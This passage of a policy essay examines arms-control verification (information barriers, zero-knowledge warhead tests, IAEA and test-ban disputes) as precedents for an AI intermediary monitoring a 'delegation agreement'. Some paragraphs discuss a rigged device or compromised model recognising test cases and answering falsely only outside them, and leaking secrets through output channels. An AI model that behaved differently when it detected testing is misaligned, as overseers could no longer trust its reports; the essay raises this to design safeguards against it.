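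Iran's fear is reasonable after two such wars in nine months. A report on where its uranium is would help anyone who wanted to bomb it. The standard safeguards agreement makes some allowance for this. If a government decides that unusual circumstances call for extended limits on access, it and the Agency must promptly arrange for the Agency to do its job within those limits. This provision could justify keeping inspectors away from a dangerous building for a time, or taking special precautions to keep their findings secret, but it is hard to see how it could justify refusing to discuss inspections at all.

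When inspectors return, they will have to start the count again. Suppose they find 400 kg of the 440.9 kg. The missing 40.9 kg would contain 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. It might be under rubble, scattered by the bombing, or in a hidden workshop, and measuring the other 400 kg would not show which.

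## Devices that measure a secret and reveal only the answer

Iran's fear that an inspection report could help someone bomb it is an example of a general problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that the access a state gives to prove its compliance can also show a rival how to defeat it. For example, inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

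This can rule out an agreement that both sides want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 from cheating in secret and lose 20 if its rival caught it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*, so the government will comply only if *p* is above one third. Satellites alone give a chance of 20%, which is too low. Inspections would raise it to 50%, but they would also expose secrets worth 8 to the government, which is more than the 5 it would gain from the agreement. The government will therefore refuse inspections, and its rival will refuse an agreement without them.

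Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races. They argue that after the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which each side could count through espionage.

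An information barrier is a device meant to avoid the trade-off by measuring something secret and showing only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Engineers developed it to check nuclear warheads and their parts. It is the closest precedent for an AI intermediary that would read a government's secret records and report only whether the government had complied.

### How one device works

The AVNG is a room-sized detector for plutonium from dismantled weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the specifications that American, Russian and IAEA experts agreed on. A Russian weapons laboratory later built the detector. Ordinary IAEA instruments would have shown inspectors the plutonium's exact composition and mass, which are secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers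 to help other countries make a bomb, so they could not have shared these details with international inspectors even if they had wanted to.

An operator places a sealed container in the AVNG's shielded chamber and closes the door. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays from the container. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so the software can detect any plutonium and calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. A ratio below 0.1 counts as weapons-grade.

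A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons in small bursts, so the software can estimate how much plutonium-240 the container holds. If it finds 130 grams and the ratio is 0.065, there are 130/0.065 = 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, or 2,130 grams of plutonium in all. With a threshold of 2 kg, the mass light turns green. The inspectors would see the same green light for 3 kg or 5 kg.

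The inspectors see only three lights, one each for the presence, grade and mass of the plutonium. The computers have no hard drives and hold secret readings only in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power. Metal shielding stops radio signals from getting in or out, and the only controls are simple switches.

### Who had it last?

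The host, whose plutonium the device measures, must know that no secrets can leak out. Checking this is called certification. The inspectors must know that a green light is correct, and checking that is called authentication.

The two checks conflict because whoever last had the device alone could have altered it. If the inspectors bring it, the host will want to take it apart in private to look for a hidden transmitter, but the inspectors will then wonder whether the host has swapped a chip. If they take it away to check, the host has to examine it again. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) adds that a host that rejected the IAEA's equipment might refuse to explain why, or even to give it back.

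The host usually supplies the equipment. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) explains that anything used in a nuclear plant must meet the host's safety and security rules. The inspectors then have the harder job of trusting a machine that belongs to the party they suspect.

The barrier also hides the readings that inspectors would normally use to see that something is wrong with a machine. Two early American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secret measurements, when no diagnostic information was available, and the engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes.

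The AVNG's designers therefore gave it two modes. In the open mode, it measures plutonium that is not secret and shows all its readings on a screen. In the secure mode, it shows only the lights. Testing in the open mode helps only if the device works the same way in both modes, since a rigged device could give correct answers during tests and false ones afterwards. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the designers addressed this by using one computer to control the mode and another to do the measuring. The link between them runs in one direction only, so the measuring computer receives no signal about which mode is on.

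That was a good precaution, but a rigged program could still defeat it. The test samples have known masses and compositions, so the program could recognize them from their radiation and give correct results only for them. Langner and colleagues mention an electronic simulator that would make this harder. It imitates the detectors' signals, so inspectors could feed in signals of their own choosing without relying on samples that the host controls.

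### The Trilateral Initiative

The AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002 so that the Agency could monitor plutonium and uranium removed from the two countries' weapons programmes. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, recounts that the participants considered checking whether objects were real warheads but chose the easier goal of checking weapons material without establishing that it came from a warhead. This was enough for keeping plutonium out of weapons, because locking away 3 kg leaves 3 kg less for weapons, whatever its history. But a green light from the AVNG would not have shown that anyone had dismantled a bomb.

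By late 2001 the two governments were close to agreeing on a model verification agreement. Shea, who ran the Agency's office for the project, blames the Bush and Putin administrations for ending it. The final report was too generous in saying that the working group had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the Agency from doing the job. Mayhew notes that the participants were still debating how to authenticate the equipment. They had agreed that all three parties should design, build and test it together, but had not yet done so.

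American and Russian scientists kept working without the Agency. In June 2009 the Russian laboratory at Sarov demonstrated the finished AVNG over three days, using plutonium samples made for the purpose. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, lists four of them. The table shows which lights should have come on for each.

| Sample | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
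|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |
| 2 kg, ratio 0.10 | Green | On the threshold | On the threshold |

The Americans were not in the room with the device. They sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, followed events by telephone and watched a video each afternoon. To make sure that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments, and handed over objects each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's recording. At one point they chose which sample to measure next. (The waving would be weaker evidence today, when software can generate convincing video.)

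The device showed the correct lights for every measurement. It also rejected a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium, and it shut down when the Russians opened a door, cut the power or pressed the emergency button.

The demonstration was less demanding than it sounds. The measurements that Kondratov and colleagues describe did not include the 2 kg sample, the only one on the thresholds, where errors are most likely. The device measured plutonium in secure mode only once. For that measurement, the operators filled in the groove that marked a container's contents as not secret, and the device had just measured the same sample in open mode.

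Luke concludes that adversaries can design such a machine together, though it takes a lot of work. The experts met twice a year at first, with monthly calls in between, but Luke's biggest lesson is that they could have communicated even more. The project also lasted so long that many of the staff changed, which caused delays.

### Norway and Britain swap roles

In 2007 Britain and Norway began working on how a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country was dismantling its nuclear weapons. To avoid passing on secrets, they swapped roles for their main exercise, in June 2009. Norway played "Torland", which was giving up its last ten nuclear bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", whose inspectors followed one bomb through dismantlement (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

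The two countries had designed an information barrier together, and each had built one. The barrier was a portable, battery-powered device with a single red or green light, and it deleted its readings after each result. The inspectors used it four times, and each time it correctly confirmed the cobalt. They also sealed doors and containers with glue containing glitter, which sets in a random pattern that is hard to copy. They photographed each seal so they could compare it later. Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls.

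At the end, the inspectors were highly confident that the object Torland had declared to be a bomb had gone through the whole process. But none of their methods could show that it had been a bomb. The two countries call this the initialization problem. The exercise also assumed, without testing, that someone had authenticated the equipment Torland supplied.

A second exercise, in December 2010, took place at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment with the roles reversed. The British hosts were told to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering anything. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building. They also could not find out how the weapon containers were built, so they could not judge how easily the hosts might fool a radiation detector. They left without a workable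 inspection plan. An information barrier controls what one instrument reveals, but inspectors also need to know enough about the surroundings to interpret its answer.

The engineers tested their device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They changed the software to improve its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. By 2015 it could recognize weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they were still working out how to interpret its answers for an unknown object in the field.

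### Spare copies and old chips

To keep either side from altering the device, the two sides can make several copies and choose among them by lot. For example, they might build three identical units together. Just before the inspection, they draw lots for which unit will make the measurement, and each side takes apart one of the other two. If the host has secretly altered one unit, it has a one-in-three chance of being used for the measurement and a one-in-three chance of being found by the inspectors. If the host has altered all three, the inspectors are certain to get an altered one. Neither side may be alone with the chosen unit between the draw and the measurement.

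Britain and Norway used a version of this idea. Their device was built from separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then examine the one taken out. After the measurement, they could examine everything except the module that had processed the readings. A UK government (2012) presentation describes a similar compromise in the 2010 exercise. The host would supply and operate the equipment, and the inspectors would get random selection and an inspection to confirm that it was sound.

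Drawing lots works only if someone who takes a unit apart can recognize an alteration. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too small to see with an ordinary microscope, and changing a few of them could falsify the light. Some researchers have therefore proposed "vintage verification", which *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes as using 1980s computers to avoid tiny components and digital complexity. The processor in the Apple II home computer had only a few thousand transistors, few enough for experts to compare with the original design one by one. Old chips also have the advantage that their makers could not have known anyone would use them to inspect warheads. They can compare a few numbers with a threshold, but they cannot run a modern AI model.

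### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that thresholds have to be broad, because narrow ones would reveal the warhead's design. But broad thresholds are easier to satisfy with a fake. The alternative is to compare each warhead with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without recording any secret data. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

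In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a set of detectors on the other side. More neutrons get through where the warhead is thin, so the counts would normally form a picture of its interior. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the number of counts needed to bring the total for a genuine warhead to the same figure everywhere. In this invented example, the figure is 1,000:

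| Detector | Loaded by the host | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 850 | 1,150 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| D | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals. For a genuine warhead, these are all about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about its shape. The fake lets too many neutrons through to detector B. A count of 1,000 typically varies randomly by about √1,000 ≈ 32, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance.

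The loaded counts must also vary randomly. If the host loaded exactly 700 counts into detector A and exactly 100 into detector D every time, only the warhead's neutron counts would vary, by about √300 ≈ 17 at A and √900 = 30 at D. After enough repetitions, the inspectors could work out the secret counts from how much the totals fluctuated.

A dishonest host could try to hide the fake by loading only 150 counts into detector B. To guard against this, the inspectors make the host prepare two sets of detectors, then toss a coin to decide which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the warhead under test. If the host has adjusted one set to suit the fake, half the time that set will end up behind the template and show a total of 850 at B. The chance of getting away with this five times in a row is 1 in 32.

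Laboratory tests have followed. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the method on metal objects, using detectors without electronics. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tested a different method, in which a gamma-ray beam makes each isotope give off its own distinctive gamma rays. The resulting fingerprint depends on the object's shape and isotopes but is not supposed to reveal either. Neither experiment used a real warhead.

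Both methods also depend on the template being real, because if it is a fake, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors might pick the template at random from missiles on duty, assuming that a government would not keep dummies there, but no detector can confirm that assumption. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that there may be no way to prove a weapon is real without opening it and checking it against a clear guide.

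Comparing copies is the easy part of checking software. A short digital fingerprint can show that the program in a command centre is identical to one that inspectors examined earlier, but not that the earlier examination was good enough or that no other program is giving the orders.

### Limiting what comes out

No treaty has yet used any of these devices to identify warheads, according to Mayhew and colleagues. The trials show that rivals can build such a device together, that it can give correct answers about known samples, and that it can keep its readings off the inspectors' screen. Because the hosts in every trial wanted the device to work, the trials do not show whether it would withstand a government determined to cheat.

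Yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors can keep changing the question. Suppose a warhead contains between 0 and 8 kg of plutonium. An inspector who could set the threshold would first ask whether there was more than 4 kg, then, depending on the answer, more than 2 or 6 kg, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers would narrow it to about 8 grams (8,000/2¹⁰). The parties therefore have to fix the threshold in advance and limit what else inspectors can vary.

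*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) similarly argues that any system for monitoring AI development should be tested for how much it leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. An hourly report on whether officers had approved every strike would reveal when a command centre was busy. A monthly report would reveal much less but would take longer to expose a violation.

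The designers of the AVNG simplified its interior as far as they could, but they relied above all on limiting its output. Three lights have only eight combinations, so even if the inspectors had secretly reprogrammed the device, the lights could pass them at most three bits of information per measurement, as long as they came on at a fixed time. One page of ordinary writing can hide thousands of bits. Limiting output matters for proposals to put an AI model in a sealed environment with both sides' secrets, because nobody can check a large model's interior as thoroughly as a 1980s chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitors for AI chips that both sides would vet, but many of the technologies they need have yet to be built or stress-tested.

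A delegation agreement could therefore restrict an AI intermediary to a short list of fixed answers. Its answers would be released at fixed times, after both sides had seen them. This would limit how much of the host's secret information could leak, even if the model were compromised. The answers could still be wrong, so the inspectors would have to test the model on cases where they already knew the answer, without revealing to the model which cases were tests.

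## Who decides that a rule was broken

When an information barrier shows a red light, someone has to decide whether the host broke its promise or the detector failed. Arms control agreements have mostly left such decisions to governments. Under the SALT agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed the evidence in private. At the IAEA, a board of member governments votes on what the inspectors report. The test-ban organization sends its data to every member, and each government judges the data for itself.

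### Rivals talking in private

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with questions about the agreements they had signed that May. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and some staff, and the two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. They had no neutral chairman and no outside experts, and could publish information about their talks only if both commissioners agreed.

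This worked well in a dispute over shelters on American missile silos. From 1973, crews modernizing Minuteman silos put up large shelters to keep out the winter weather. The Soviet Union complained that its satellites could not see the work underneath, which might have included enlarging the silos. The Americans answered that the shelters were only for the weather, but in 1977, after long discussions in the commission, they cut the size of the shelters by almost half. SALT II later banned silo shelters that impeded verification.

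Neither side gave up much in the compromise, because the crews could still work in winter and the Soviet satellites had a better view. The United States did not have to admit a violation, and no politician had to defend a concession in public.

The commission failed to settle a dispute over a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which an American satellite photographed under construction in the summer of 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inland could also help to direct a missile defence. This one was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across some 4,000 km of Soviet territory. The Soviet delegation claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. The Americans replied that it closely resembled the radar at Pechora, which the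 Soviet Union acknowledged was for early warning.

Both sides agreed on what stood at Krasnoyarsk and disagreed only about its purpose, so better photographs would not have ended the argument. The Soviet Union responded by complaining about American radars in Greenland and Britain. President Reagan took the dispute public in January 1984, when he told Congress that the Krasnoyarsk radar was almost certainly a violation. A year later he called it a violation without that qualification. In 1987 the Soviet government let a few members of Congress look around the unfinished building.

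In October 1989, six years after the discovery, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, and the United States had made clear that it would not sign one while the radar stood.

Private talks work well for settling ambiguous cases where one side can change its behaviour without giving up much. Krasnoyarsk was harder, because the only real remedy was to demolish the radar, and the Soviet government would have had to admit that its explanation was false. A dispute over whether an AI system advises officers or makes their decisions could easily be just as hard to settle, because the two sides might agree on what software a command centre runs and still disagree about the software's role.

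### A vote on the inspectors' report

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding charter, sets out what happens when inspectors find a breach:

1. The inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states.
2. The Board calls on the country to correct any non-compliance that the Board finds.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
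4. If the country does not put things right within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the Agency's assistance. It can also recommend suspending the country's membership rights, which takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference, where all members sit. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state.

The wording suggests that inspectors make the first judgement, but in Iran's case the Agency's staff described what they had found and what Iran had not explained, and the Board decided whether this amounted to non-compliance.

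The case began with man-made uranium particles that inspectors had found at several places Iran had never declared. The Agency reported to its members on 31 May 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a Reuters report in the Kyabram Free Press. The Board based its finding on Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly, and did not find that Iran was building a bomb. A summary of the resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), also lists the complaint that Iran had not applied the rule requiring early notice of new facilities.

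Nineteen votes are 54% of the Board's 35 seats, but they were enough because the IAEA does not count abstentions. A country that wants neither to defend Iran nor to offend it can therefore abstain without blocking the finding.

The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. Reporting Iran needed a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, and the Board did not pass one for 15 months. In the meantime, in June 2026, it ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, as Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) reports. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to that month, apparently confusing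 the two resolutions.)

The Board finally reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The remaining member could not vote because it was behind on its payments, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The Board had last reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council then ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. A repeat is unlikely, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. The Arms Control Association reports that both countries joined Iran in a statement saying the Board's decision had no legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter.

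Eight days after the Board's vote, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the existing sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the Council had finished with Iran's nuclear programme in October 2025, when an earlier resolution expired. When the Council met to discuss the referral in October 2026, Russia denied that the meeting was legal, according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026).

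Russia and China were outvoted on the Board, where no country has a veto, but then blocked the next step in the Security Council, where both can veto. If the United States and China signed a delegation agreement that sent violations to the Security Council, each could veto its own punishment. The agreement would need some other penalty, such as releasing the other side from a matching limit.

### Data for every government, a verdict from none

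The dispute over an alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020 shows what happens when the evidence is weak and each government judges the same data for itself.

The American official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large cavity (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The United States had voiced concerns about Chinese testing before but had never directly accused China of violating the test ban. A Chinese spokesman, Lin Jian, called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with other countries.

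The test-ban organization's head, Robert Floyd, responded the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said that the network had not detected any event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the date in question, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding.

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, published more of the evidence. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75 from about 720 km away, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. Floyd then confirmed in a second statement, published by the CTBTO, that the network had recorded two events 12 seconds apart. The events were far below the size at which the network can identify a nuclear test, so it could not determine their cause.

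Both statements can be true, but the first was easy to misread. Floyd was answering a question about tests of hundreds of tonnes, and the network cannot reliably identify a test that produces such a weak signal. He could have made the same statement whether or not a test took place, but many readers probably took it to mean that the network had ruled out a Chinese test.

Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* shows the effect. They searched earthquake databases, found no tremor at the test site on the day of the alleged test, and cited Floyd's first statement as further support. They also compared satellite images of one group of tunnels from before and after that day and saw no significant changes. They acknowledged that this evidence could not rule out a test, which could have been elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace.

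Floyd mentioned the two events only in the second statement. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the reason unclear and suspects that the organization had been in contact with the United States. A simpler explanation is that Yeaw had by then given the exact time, 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, so the organization's analysts knew which few seconds of the recordings to examine.

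An AI intermediary could cause the same confusion by reporting "no violation detected" when its sensors could not have detected one. Every negative finding should come with an estimate of how likely the monitor was to detect a violation of that kind.

### From five tonnes to more than a kiloton

The formula that relates magnitude to yield for tests in hard rock gives

log₁₀ *Y* = (2.75 − 4.45)/0.75 ≈ −2.27

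so *Y* is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tonnes of TNT. This is within the range of 3 to 15 tonnes that Osugi attributes to NORSAR. The American estimate is 10 tons. The formula comes from much larger explosions, so nobody should put much weight on the exact figure. NORSAR's head of verification, Ben Dando, suggested tens of tons in an early interview, as NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports.

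All these estimates assume that the explosion was in solid contact with the rock. If China muffled it in a cavity, the true yield would be much higher. According to a US National Academy of Sciences study cited by Liang, the greatest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in salt, and the expected reduction in other rock is only a factor of 20 to 40.

Liang treats these factors as reductions in apparent yield, so 5.4 tonnes in a salt cavity would mean a true yield of 5.4 × 70 ≈ 380 tonnes. Seismologists also apply the factor of 70 to the size of the waves. The same explosion without a cavity would then have had a magnitude of 2.75 + log₁₀ 70 ≈ 4.60, which the formula converts to about 1,600 tonnes. The results differ because wave size grows more slowly than yield in the formula.

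| Setting | Factor | True yield if the factor applies to apparent yield | True yield if it applies to wave size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 1 | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| Cavity in rock, low estimate | 20 | 110 tonnes | 290 tonnes |
| Cavity in rock, high estimate | 40 | 220 tonnes | 740 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes |

The figures for rock are probably the better guide, because China's known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but a salt lake differs from the deep salt dome where the American test achieved a decoupling factor of about 70.

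The tremor may not have been an explosion. NORSAR found that the pressure waves were strong relative to the shear waves, a pattern an explosion can produce, but warned that a small earthquake can look the same at a single station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge, but Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the tremor was anything but an explosion.

Rombach's view in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) is closer to the American one. He argues that the second signal could have come from the cavity collapsing 12 seconds after the blast. A collapse would happen at the site of the blast, but the coordinates in Floyd's second statement put the two events about 59 km apart. A location based on one distant station can easily be wrong by that much, so the published locations don't rule out a collapse, but they don't support it either. Osugi estimates that they also lie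 more than 100 km from the test site, while Rombach places the event directly beneath it.

### The evidence that governments keep to themselves

Some governments have evidence besides the network's recordings. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, argues that the United States is clearly relying on secret intelligence, because DiNanno also described Chinese preparations for larger tests. Ford, who once held DiNanno's post, finds the charge highly credible. His judgment carries some weight, but outsiders cannot check it, and Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any other intelligence.

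China probably has useful evidence as well. Its earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers, but foreigners cannot see most of the data. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, argues in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that recordings from more stations could settle the matter. Rombach counts China's failure to offer a convincing explanation against it. This would be unfair if China had no evidence to release, but China could release recordings from stations much closer to Lop Nur than the one in Kazakhstan.

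Governments without their own intelligence have little evidence for judging whether a rule was broken. Rombach advises Germany to take the possibility of a Chinese violation seriously while acknowledging that the seismic evidence is inconclusive. A country friendlier to China could read the same recordings and reasonably decide that no violation had occurred.

### The inspection that nobody could request

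Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that the sensor network "was never meant to stand alone" (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). The test-ban treaty also provides for consultation between members, voluntary transparency and on-site inspections, but none of these is available until the treaty enters into force.

If it were in force, the United States could put a question to China directly and China would have to answer within 48 hours. The United States could also demand an inspection without asking first. The treaty, in the text published by the CTBTO (2023), sets a fast timetable:

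| Time after the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 6 hours | The organization's director-general informs the accused state |
| Within about 3 days | The accused state explains itself |
| Within 4 days | The Executive Council votes |
| Within 6 days | The inspectors arrive |

The request for an inspection may rely on the network's data, on a state's own satellites and sensors, or on both. Up to 40 inspectors, none of them from the accusing or the accused state, may work for 60 days, and the Council can extend that by another 70. The Council can stop the inspection by majority vote after the inspectors' first report, and it must approve any drilling.

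The inspection needs at least 30 votes from the Council's 51 members to go ahead, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA's finding against Iran in June 2025 had the support of 19 of 35 members, or 54%, and would have failed under this rule, which requires 59%.

Seats on the Council are divided by region. North America and Western Europe have 10, and Eastern Europe, which includes Russia, has 7. Even if the United States won all 17 of those votes, it would need 13 more from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. To vote yes, many of those governments would have to risk their relations with China over a seismic signal that NORSAR could not interpret.

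The Council can also penalize an accuser whose request it decides was frivolous or abusive. It can make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

A single inspection also could not have covered both published locations in the Lop Nur case. They are about 59 km apart, and an inspection area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres or stretch more than 50 km in any direction. No state has to accept two inspections at once, so the United States would have had to choose a place, perhaps using its secret intelligence.

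Inspectors would also have needed to arrive quickly, because the radioactive gases that give the best evidence of a recent nuclear explosion mostly decay within days or months. By February 2026, more than five years after the alleged test, inspectors would have had to look for the cavity itself, using instruments that detect small changes in gravity or in how well the ground conducts electricity.

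Osugi suggests that China could have prevented suspicion by giving notice of large chemical explosions. But the voluntary notices would cover only blasts of 300 tonnes or more, and an ordinary explosion of about 5 tonnes could have caused this signal.

The inspectors would report facts, including how much access they had received, but they would not give the verdict either. The accused state could add its comments, and the Council would then consider whether anyone had broken the treaty. Most decisions of substance need two thirds of its members, or 34 votes, so sending inspectors could be easier than condemning a country based on what they found.

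### Accusations that nobody makes

Inspections face obstacles besides winning a vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes challenge inspections much easier to start, because opponents must find the votes to stop one. Yet no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

Accusing another state of breaking a rule is risky. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious. It may have to reveal what its spies know in order to tell inspectors where to go. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return, so a government with secrets of its own has a reason to stay quiet even when its suspicions are sound.

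Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual computer activity should trigger AI inspections automatically. No government would then have to accuse China or the United States by name. Their monitoring network would combine data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. If a data centre used far more power than its declared work required, for example, inspectors would investigate. The parties would have to agree on the threshold before any of them knew whom it would affect.

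Automatic triggers would produce false alarms, as nuclear accounting does. Suppose a monitor checks 200 data centres once a month, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. False alarms would then cause an average of 200 × 12 × 0.01 = 24 needless inspections a year. Such frequent inspections might be an advantage if they were short, since a visit would no longer imply guilt. If each one exposed military secrets, the parties would soon insist on a higher threshold for triggering inspections, and the monitor would miss more violations.

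Power use could reveal a large training run, but it would reveal little about who makes decisions in a command centre. A delegation agreement would need different triggers, such as officers approving strikes faster than anyone could read the files. A government that knew the rule could program its software to wait a minute before recording each approval, so the parties would also need checks that the government could not anticipate.

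### Should the technical body give the verdict?

The main argument against letting inspectors decide is that they need the cooperation of the states they judge. A government may let in inspectors who only measure its uranium but refuse those who can also rule that it broke the agreement. Governments also have intelligence that inspectors lack, and they bear the consequences of a verdict, which may include sanctions or war.

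Technical staff can also admit what they do not know more easily when someone else decides whether a rule was broken. Floyd could acknowledge that the cause of the 2020 tremors was uncertain because nobody expected him to rule on whether China had committed a violation. Someone who had to make that decision would have been under pressure to sound more certain.

However, governments tend to judge their friends and enemies differently. Russia and China voted against both the finding on Iran in 2025 and the referral in 2026, though Iran's conduct had changed considerably in between. States without their own experts are likely to follow an ally. If no neutral party interprets the evidence, that job falls to the accuser and the accused, who each have an interest in the answer.

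The separation is never complete. When Floyd described what the network had not detected, he had to choose which events counted as consistent with a nuclear test, and that choice affected how people saw the charge.

The Syrian case is some evidence that a technical body can name a culprit and survive. In 2018 the chemical weapons organization's member governments voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, but the organization kept working, and in 2021 the member governments suspended Syria's voting rights.

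The parties to a delegation agreement could divide the work in a similar way. They could write as many rules as possible in terms of facts and let the technical body make final findings on those facts. The Open Skies dispute over Kaliningrad, for instance, was about a few distances on a map. An AI intermediary might determine how many strikes had gone ahead without a named officer's approval, while the governments decided whether three in a year was a fault or a violation.

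The AI should also be free to answer "cannot tell", if the agreement says what happens next. In a delegation agreement, that answer could automatically give human inspectors access to the records in question within a day or two, before anyone had time to alter them.

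## What makes a technical body independent: money, staff and sources of information

The more weight a technical body's findings carry, the more governments have to gain from controlling it. Outsiders cannot measure whether its staff are fair-minded, but they can find out who has power over them: who appoints and removes the head, who funds the body, who can refuse an inspector, where the information comes from and who can change a report before others see it.

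In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue that governments create bodies they do not fully control because doing so serves their own ends. They identify independence as one of the two key properties of such organizations, along with centralization. A government that would never admit an American officer to its reactor may admit an IAEA inspector, even an American one, to do much the same work.

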